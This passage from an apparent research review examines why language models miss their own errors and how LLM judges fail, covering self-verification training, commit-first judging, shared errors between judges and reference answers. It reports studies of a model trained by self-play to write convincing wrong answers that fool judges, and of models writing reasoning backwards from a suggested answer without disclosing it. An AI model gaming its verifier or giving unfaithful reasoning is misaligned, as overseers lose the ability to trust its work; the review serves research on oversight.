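Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a formal explanation for why models miss their own errors. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal values. For each step of writing, they use a matrix to describe how a disturbance carries over to the next step, and they multiply these matrices together. If the product has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more, some disturbances never fade. They argue that the model then can't detect its own error, because the error has distorted the predictions the model would need to compare it against.

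The theory assumes that the internal values at each token equal those at the previous token plus an update. A transformer instead adds updates from layer to layer within each token. The theory also treats the user's errors as inserted text and the model's own errors as disturbances, whereas Tsui inserted both kinds of error as text.

Its account of "Wait" requires a word's relative effect on the internal values to exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But the theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, and the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu explain Tsui's result using ρ = 0.95, but their own theorem predicts no blind spot at that value for "Wait" to remove.

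Their experimental results are also inconsistent. They report an average blind spot rate of 64.5% for four models, but the rates they list for these models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. Tsui's explanation, which is based on training data, has much better support.

### Training models to check

Training might teach a model to recompute answers or only to recognise typical errors. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared checking MATH-500 answers by solving the problem again with checking them without re-solving it. The table shows how three models judged their first answers. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

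| Model | Way of checking | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Solving again | 87% | 33% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without solving | 77% | 22% | 78% |
| Qwen2-7B | Solving again | 90% | 33% | 79% |
| Qwen2-7B | Without solving | 76% | 30% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving again | 91% | 43% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without solving | 83% | 32% | 75% |

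Solving the problem again made all three models accept more answers, both right and wrong, and clearly improved balanced accuracy only for Qwen2-7B. Ma and colleagues suspect that the first solution, which is still in the context, influences the second. They also found that models tended to solve the problem again even when told not to. Recomputation therefore seems common when models check mathematics in writing, though it isn't very independent of the first solution.

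Ma and colleagues trained models on checks that don't solve the problem again. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,111 examples of attempts, checks and corrections, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. But training on the same number of long chains of thought written by a stronger model gave 80.2%, so learning to check can explain only a small part of the gain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, then made the checks more accurate. It is unclear whether the model learned sound tests or just typical signs of error.

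### Learning only to verify

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three Qwen2.5 models only for correct verdicts on their own answers. Half of the answers in each batch were wrong, so accepting every answer was no better than guessing. The models still became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.7% after training to verify and 20.2% after training to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% and 38.9%, and its solutions were about a quarter as long after training to verify.

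The models' improvement at solving problems points towards recomputation. As Chen and colleagues describe the training, the verifier sees the question and the answer but not the reasoning, so it can't look for faults in the steps. It has to solve the problem or judge whether the answer is plausible, and practice at solving would explain the improvement. But Chen and colleagues did not test how the models reached their verdicts, which they could have done by comparing the wrong answers a model accepted with its ability to solve the same problems.

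They did test the models on solutions by a different model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| 3B | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 7B | 64% | 69% | 70% |

All three models improved after training to verify, so they had not just memorised their own typical mistakes. Training to solve helped only the largest model, but it helped that model almost as much as training to verify did. We would expect this if the largest model checks by recomputing, since getting better at solving would then make it better at verifying. For the smaller models, solving and verifying seem to be more separate skills.

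### Training to answer and verify together

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained a model to solve problems and verify its answers at the same time, using its recent solutions as verification exercises. As a model improves, most of its solutions are right, so it could earn a high reward by accepting all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave more reward for rejecting a wrong solution to an easy problem or accepting a right solution to a hard one.

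If a share q of the model's solutions to a problem are right, the model gets a reward of 2(1 − q) for accepting a right solution and 2q for rejecting a wrong one. Accepting everything and rejecting everything then both give an average reward of 2q(1 − q), so the model can't gain by judging the problem's difficulty instead of the solution. That shortcut can make probes look better than they are. The model could still learn to recognise its own typical errors, because it trains only on its own solutions.

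The trained 7-billion-parameter model gave correct verdicts on 87.2% of its MATH-500 solutions, up from 73.2% for the model before training. But 83.6% of the trained model's solutions had the right answer, so accepting every solution would have scored nearly as well. It accepted almost all the right solutions and about three-quarters of the wrong ones, according to a rough estimate from the published scores. On AIME 2024, a smaller trained model gave correct verdicts 56.7% of the time, about what it would have scored by rejecting every solution.

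The verdicts did little to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions per problem and used its verdicts to weight a vote among them. The weighted vote was 87.2% accurate on MATH-500, compared with 86.0% for a simple majority vote. On AIME 2025, it was 19.0% accurate, compared with 21.7% for the majority vote. These results provide no evidence that the model reliably recomputes its answers.

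Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) also trained solving and verifying together in *Trust, But Verify*, to counter what they call "superficial self-reflection". Their verifier criticises a complete solution and scores it. With the reasoning in view, it can earn rewards by finding faults in the steps or by recomputing, so better verification scores alone wouldn't show which it had learned.

### Locating the error step by step

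Samanta and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the training. They have the model write one complete step at a time. If the model judges its answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step and continues from the step before it. They instruct the model to find the first step whose claims don't follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and not to solve the problem again.

The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. They used the answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, and the models then corrected 15% to 31% of them, about a third more than when the same reasoning appeared as continuous text. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when they went back far enough that the steps they kept contained no error, although the researchers relied on a panel of three Claude models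 to locate the first error.

This method divides the check into smaller ones, each of which the model may be able to derive in full. It doesn't teach the model anything new, and it doesn't rely on the model redoing the whole problem or remembering typical errors. It might catch the primes problem's false claim that both numbers must be odd, because that claim doesn't follow from any earlier step. But a model can also approve a step because it sounds right.

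Without the answer key, the models rejected 76% of wrong answers and accepted 75% of right ones. In later rounds they rejected a growing share of the right answers, partly because the right answers a model accepts leave the loop, while those it tends to reject stay in it. Overall, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. If these shares were the same for every model, the loop would raise accuracy only for models that start with less than about 73% of their answers right.

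Samanta and colleagues also tried a check in which the model writes questions about the facts and calculations in its answer, then answers them without seeing the original answer. With this check, the model flagged 59% of its wrong answers, up from 55%, and flagged no more right answers than before.

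## How seeing the answer affects an LLM judge

When Samanta and colleagues hid the original answer from the model in their last check, the model caught only slightly more errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou found a much larger effect. A small model accepted 71.9% of wrong answers to school mathematics problems when the prompt told it to recompute them, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. These wrong answers were unusual because they came from a model that Zhou had trained to satisfy such a judge.

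### Training a model to satisfy a judge

Zhou used self-play, in which one model writes answers, grades them and learns from the grades. The main model was Qwen3-4B, and the problems came from a set called GSM8K. Each round had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
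3. Training makes the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

The model had to answer in a short format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. A program also checked the answers against the correct ones, but training did not use these results.

On 1,319 new problems, training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of all answers that were right stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, so by the end it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

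Training had changed the answers as well as the judge. Zhou had the original, untrained model grade the wrong answers to 128 of the problems, and it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and well laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for being correct instead of for passing the judge. Accuracy then rose by three percentage points, and the judge did not become more lenient.

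The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that rarely errs has little to exploit. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, about 84% of its answers were right before training, and the gap after training was nine points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly got right, the judge did not start accepting too many answers. Results also varied when Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B. The judge's acceptance rate rose well above the true accuracy in three runs and hardly changed in the other two.

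### Asking for recomputation and requiring an answer

The judge's standard prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Zhou also tried a stronger prompt, instructing the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. This lowered the false acceptance rate only from about 89% to 71.9%.

In commit-first judging, the candidate answer stayed in the prompt, but the judge had to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. The candidate passed only if they matched. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time, and it accepted 1.2% of wrong candidates, probably one out of about 90. A Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted 3.5% of wrong answers under the same rule.

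Hiding the candidate completely gave almost the same result on the full test set, where Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Zhou concludes that a judge can see the candidate without harm if it commits to its own answer first.

Zhou also used the hidden-candidate check as the reward in self-play. Across three runs, the check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model had nothing to exploit. But the model's accuracy hardly changed.

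### The limit on an independent judge

The limit on a recomputing verifier's false acceptance rate follows from what has to happen for a wrong answer to pass. Let g be the correct answer, a the candidate and b the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if b = a. If a is wrong, a judge that accepts it must also have got b wrong. Over all the wrong candidates,

P(b = a) ≤ P(b ≠ g) = 1 − s,

where s is the judge's solve accuracy on those problems. With a solve accuracy of 0.93, the judge can accept at most 7% of wrong candidates. With a solve accuracy of 0.24, the limit is 76%, which offers very little protection.

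This inequality needs only exact matching. Independence matters because researchers usually measure s without showing the judge a candidate. If the candidate influences b, the judge's accuracy may be much lower than the measured s, and its false acceptance rate can exceed the limit.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems by itself, and about 80% of the candidate answers were wrong. Even if all of the judge's mistakes fell on the problems with wrong candidate answers, its error rate there would be about 9%. The commit-first judge's error rate stayed well below this because its wrong answers rarely matched the candidate's.

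The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted 71.9%, roughly ten times the 7% limit. Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate influenced the judge's verdicts, and uses a result from information theory to estimate by how much. If the acceptance rate exceeds the limit by Δ, the judge's own solution must contain at least 2Δ² nats of information about the candidate. Here Δ = 0.719 − 0.07, so the minimum is about 1.2 bits, slightly more than the answer to one yes-or-no question can carry. The calculation assumes that the judge produced a solution and compared it with the candidate, as instructed.

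### Did the judges have equal room to reason?

The recomputing judge and the commit-first judge probably differed in how much they could reason, although Zhou says they differed only in whether they committed first. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed two scores followed by an explanation, so a judge following that order would give its verdict before writing any reasoning. In the experiments with Gemma's answers, the judge that solved the problems itself had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens.

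Zhou doesn't state the token limit for the commit-first judge on GSM8K, but the judge could probably reason at length in writing. It reached 97% accuracy, while the same model with its reasoning off solved only about 30% of the 128 problems.

This also weakens the comparison with the 7% limit, because the 93% solve accuracy presumably required reasoning too. If the recomputing judge had no room to reason, its solve accuracy may have been 30% or less, which would put the limit at 70% or more, and its false acceptance rate of 71.9% would not clearly exceed that. But to accept that many wrong answers by recomputing, the judge would have had to reach the candidate's exact wrong number almost every time it erred. A compatibility check is a much more likely explanation. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from committing to an answer and how much from having room to work one out.

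Zhou's experiments with computer programs are a fairer comparison, because both judges had large token limits (12,288 for judging and 24,576 for solving). Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose the one it rated best. Zhou compared how often the judge accepted its choice with how often that program passed its tests. The gap was 38 percentage points for a Qwen3-8B judge, and fell to 23 when the judge committed to its own solution first. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, committing first increased the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong. Committing first therefore seems to help even when the ordinary judge can reason, but much less than it did on GSM8K, and only if the judge can solve the problem.

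The wording of the instructions could matter more than either change. With a strict prompt, a Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted its chosen programs at a rate 11 points below their test pass rate. With a lenient prompt, it accepted the same programs at a rate 72 points above their pass rate.

The GSM8K results may also overstate how well commit-first judging works, because the generator couldn't reason and the judge apparently could. Most of the generator's wrong answers were to problems the judge found easy. A generator that reasons fully fails mainly on problems a similar judge will also find hard, and the judge may repeat the generator's mistakes. None of Zhou's models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

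### Why three judges were hardly better than one

A natural remedy is to use several judges and accept an answer only if they all agree. Zhou tried this with models from three developers. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted in one run. The last row is the product of the three separate rates.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
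| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if their errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

After self-play, the three judges together accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 47%, so those rates explain most of the 55%, and shared errors explain the other eight points. Before self-play, the individual error rates were lower but shared errors made a larger difference. The judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if they had been independent. The 55% is the lowest figure from three runs, which averaged 65%.

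Zhou suggests that the judges share errors because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Instead, all three accept 73% of the plausible ones and almost none of the others, or about 36% overall. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73%. No rule for combining the votes can fix this if more acceptances always count in an answer's favour, because every vote depends on how plausible the answer looks.

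Rewarding the model only when all three judges agreed raised their joint false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for a Qwen3-14B judge that took no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the model had learned to write answers that convince judges in general.

Judges also share errors on answers that weren't optimized to fool them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three LLM judges with another kind of judge, called a decision model. On the 92 health questions that the decision model got wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been 27.5%.

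### Judges that can't answer the question

If a judge recomputes, its verdicts should be much less reliable on questions that it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and another 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning came from an existing set. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers.

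The researchers then had five of the models act as judges and let them reason before each verdict. In one task, the judge chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It had either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or an expert's. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

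| Judge | Had it answered correctly? | No reference | Its own reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

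Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly. This suggests that judges draw on their ability to answer the questions themselves, although errors on hard questions may also be harder to spot by any method. Most judges still did somewhat better than chance on these questions, so they must have noticed some faults without knowing the right answer.

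Having the judge write a reference first is similar to commit-first judging, and it had the effect that Zhou's argument predicts. It helped when the judge's own answer was right, but usually made the verdict slightly worse when that answer was wrong, because the judge was then comparing both candidates with a mistake. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the answers were their own, especially if they had no reference or had written it themselves.

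An expert's reference answer removed most of the difference between the two kinds of question. It even allowed Qwen2.5-7B to judge better than GPT-4o did without one. Krumdick and colleagues attribute this to the reference being correct, not to a person having written it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges agreed with experts about as well with GPT-4o's verified answers (0.61) as with an expert's (0.69). Subtly wrong references lowered agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference. References copied from other questions did not lower it (0.50).

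Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 questions taken from the existing set, and 15 of these references had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

### What a reference can and can't do

A judge given a reference answer no longer has to solve the problem. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. Removing the reference from the prompt lowered the accuracy of 11 of the 12 models by 5.6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The other model, which has one billion parameters, did worse than guessing with or without the reference.

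Even when a judge has a reference answer, its comparison can be shallow. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference or gave an equivalent but unsimplified formula.

A reference also helps less when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference improved verdicts on questions with a single answer, but that a correct reference summary alone did not help with news summaries. Giving the judge the original article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that are justified), but adding the reference summary undid 82% of that improvement. A good summary may differ from the reference, so a mismatch is weak evidence of poor quality.

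A judge can't find some errors by recomputing because it lacks the necessary material. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages on the subject but replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range. In a larger test with three judges that differed widely in price, the highest balanced accuracy without the source was 59%, and the lowest with it was 78%.

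For questions of fact, a judge can look up evidence instead of deriving an answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a grader that searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence what it finds. This grader makes fewer errors overall than judges that see only reference answers, mainly because it recognises right answers that the references omit, but it is no better at rejecting wrong ones. The comparison doesn't show how much hiding the candidate answer from the search contributes, because the other judges had no retrieved evidence.

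### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge given a reference answer may still rely on its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. If the question is about a goalkeeper and the answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be another goalkeeper or an unrelated person. Following this reference should be easy, since the judge only has to compare two names.

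On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when an unrelated answer replaced the correct reference. The 13 judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the false reference. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, so GPT-4o may have accepted answers only if they fitted both the reference and its own knowledge. When the false references were the judges' own wrong answers, the judges followed them almost as well as correct references.

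GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points in every test. Training to reason also seemed to help, since Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions and its reasoning version lost 14. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step reduced its loss when the replacements were plausible, but increased it from 49 points to 66 on the science questions.

In Zhou's experiments, judges accepted wrong sums that they could have corrected. When given false references, however, judges used their own knowledge even when they should have ignored it. The kind of knowledge may explain the difference. A model can recall a familiar fact in a single pass, but a word problem takes several steps, which may not fit in one pass. The false references caused less trouble on questions about fast-changing facts, which models are less likely to know firmly. Firm knowledge made a similar difference for the people in Richter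 and colleagues' experiments.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A written calculation that ends in the candidate's answer doesn't prove that the model derived it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the computations inside Claude found that it sometimes works backwards from an answer the user suggests, choosing intermediate steps that lead to it. For example, if a user suggests that five times some difficult quantity is 4, a model can write that the quantity is 0.8 without calculating it. This looks like independent confirmation to someone who reads only the written steps.

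Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied the same behaviour using multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning to justify it without mentioning the hint. Probes trained on the models' internal values could predict such reasoning before the model began writing it.

A commit-first judge that can see the candidate answer might fit its reasoning to that answer. Zhou's judge evidently seldom did this, since it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers whether or not it saw the candidate. But the test problems were easy for a model that could reason. The risk may be greater when the model can't find the answer itself, and hiding the candidate is the only sure way to remove it.

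### When checking an answer first helps

Seeing a wrong answer can also improve a model's reasoning. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, gave models mathematics problems, suggested that the answer might be 1, and told them to check this before solving each problem. The suggestion was nearly always wrong, yet accuracy rose for every model they tested. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 61.6% to 74.5%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 90.9% to 95.8%. On graduate-level science questions, where the suggestion was a random option, the gains were only one to five percentage points.

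Wu and Yao illustrate their explanation with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A model that first checks whether the ball could cost $1 has to work out that the bat would then cost $2 and the total would be $3. This makes it write down both conditions, which it can use to find the right answer.

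The check in this example is a certificate check, because the model substitutes the answer into the conditions. The choice of wrong answer doesn't matter much, since suggesting 2025 instead of 1 gave similar results. An arbitrary number on its own gives the model no reasoning to copy and little reason to accept it, whereas Zhou's candidates came with worked solutions, and training had made them convincing.

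Wu and Yao's other results also suggest that a candidate's reasoning can do more harm than its answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B write a program and then improve it. On one set of problems, the model solved 81.1% in a single attempt, 90.2% when the second prompt contained only the first program, and 85.9% when that prompt also contained the reasoning behind the program.

Some of the improvement may come from writing more, since checking first made the models' replies 22% to 46% longer. Length is less likely to explain the gains in reasoning models, which wrote hardly any more than usual. The method also made some answers worse, especially in smaller models. In one problem, a model correctly rejected the suggested profit of $1 from renovating a house, but then misread a 150% increase in value as a final value of 150% of the original and gave another wrong answer.

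## When solving the problem again repeats the error

Hiding the candidate prevents it from influencing the verifier's solution, but the verifier may still make the same mistake as the generator and accept the candidate because the two answers match. Zhou's hidden-candidate check worked well because the judge could solve nearly all the problems. When a model checks its own work, however, its solve accuracy may be close to zero on the problems it got wrong, and Zhou's limit on false acceptances would then offer almost no protection.

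### Misreading a scan twice

Jin and colleagues studied six open vision-language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets, then judged its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. The problem may be worse for medical images. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general images.

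The researchers then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. This gave 122,364 verdicts. Some verifiers are more lenient than others, and some models' errors are more convincing, so the researchers adjusted for both. After adjustment, the odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had produced the wrong answer itself. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would then accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

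A model might accept its own errors because it generally favours its own answers, or because it misreads the image the same way both times. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7.1 percentage points more when the answers were wrong, so general self-preference doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. However, the difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4, and it wasn't statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

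Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. With accuracy that low, even a verifier that answers each question without seeing the first answer could accept up to 92% of the wrong answers.

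Comparing the candidate with a fresh answer was a worse check than asking for a verdict directly. The comparison accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while asking directly accepted between 68% and 76%. Its average balanced accuracy was also lower (52.6% compared with 55.5%), and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The models relied partly on the images, since replacing each image with a similar one eliminated about a third of the acceptances. But the replacements eliminated nearly as many correct acceptances as false ones, so relying on the image did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

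### A visual test that hides both answers

Jin and colleagues designed a method called MirageCheck to make the second look at the image different from the first. It rechecks only the answers that the model has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate, which produces a rival answer.
2. Without the image, it compares the two answers and writes a neutral question about a visible feature that would distinguish them.
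3. In a new session, it sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes.
4. It then receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. If it doesn't choose the candidate, it withdraws its acceptance.

Suppose the candidate answer is "pneumonia" and the rival is "collapsed lung". The question might be whether the lung reaches the chest wall, which it doesn't when air has collected around a collapsed lung. Even a wrong rival answer can help the model decide what to look for, and it isn't counted as a vote against the candidate.

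In a preliminary version of this test, the models withdrew 23.9% of their false acceptances and 12.1% of their correct ones. In doing so, they caught 2,809 errors but rejected 1,064 right answers.

Across the five datasets, the full method lowered the average false acceptance rate from 73% to 40% and raised balanced accuracy from 55.5% to 61.2%. These averages imply that the acceptance rate for correct answers also fell, from about 84% to 62%. Much of the change therefore came from the models accepting fewer answers overall, although they also became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On MedXpert-QA, the full method's balanced accuracy was only 51.8%, slightly below that of ordinary verification.

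The strongest alternative had the model describe the relevant findings before it saw the candidate. Its false acceptance rate averaged 59%, about 19 points higher than MirageCheck's. Elsewhere, the paper gives the difference as 14.6 points without explaining the discrepancy.

In another experiment, five models often failed to use a decisive fact even when the prompt supplied it, which suggests why better observations may not be enough. The models judged proposed answers about whether a structure lay left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included an irrelevant coordinate.

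MirageCheck also didn't help the models find better answers. Over five rounds in which each model checked and revised its answers, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary verification and barely changed with MirageCheck, ending at 41.3%. As with Gemma's trivia answers, a model can detect an error without knowing enough to correct it.

### Errors that return in every sample

Text models also repeat some of their mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. To find such errors, they recorded a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as the first, they counted the error as self-consistent.

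In a test of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the wrong answer changes when the question is asked again. The number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, asking again may therefore expose a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

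The researchers then compared several ways of detecting errors. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Measuring how much sampled answers differ | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |
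| The same probe combined with one on another model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The third method was almost certain to fail on self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no differences between samples. The other methods' drop in performance is more informative, because it suggests that when a model always gives the same wrong answer, its verdict and internal values also show less sign of the error.

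A second model may not share the error. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The Llama model might still accept more than 9.6% of those wrong answers, because it could give the same answer in some samples but not others, or rate the answer as plausible when shown it. It is also much larger, so it may have learned more of the facts.

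Tan and colleagues found that the second model's size mattered more than its developer in the combined probe. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 with a Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. With models of about 70 billion parameters, it rose to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama.

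### Checking across model families

Using another company's model as the verifier is a common way to avoid repeated errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measures the benefit as verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If a model is right 60% of the time and 67% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the verifier gain is seven percentage points. This is the expected improvement from generating new answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts. In experiments with up to ten attempts, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

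The study compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when they checked answers from other families. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking.

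The comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking answers with a model from another family. The gain can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. When the strongest models checked other families, many of the answers came from weaker models, which had more room to improve. Zhou and colleagues also found that weaker models make errors that are easier to catch. Jin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models have particular trouble with their own errors, because it adjusted for differences between generators.

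*When Does Verification Pay Off?* suggests that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognise, another check of the same kind will find few of the errors that remain.

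This explanation is plausible, but counting phrases doesn't show whether a model performed a useful check. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely changed an answer after reviewing it. Some errors may therefore survive because the model repeats them, even if the first review removed very few errors.

Gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it.

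### Do developers' models share the same errors?

Models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, the figures would have been about 13% and 33%.

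Random choice is a weak baseline for this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

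Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges that checked answers only by recomputation, marking another model's answer right if it matched the judge's own. A judge generally overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the errors they shared, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that saw another model's answer and had to say whether it was right. They first measured how similarly two models answered multiple-choice questions:

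similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how much two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so a score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies predict. The measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

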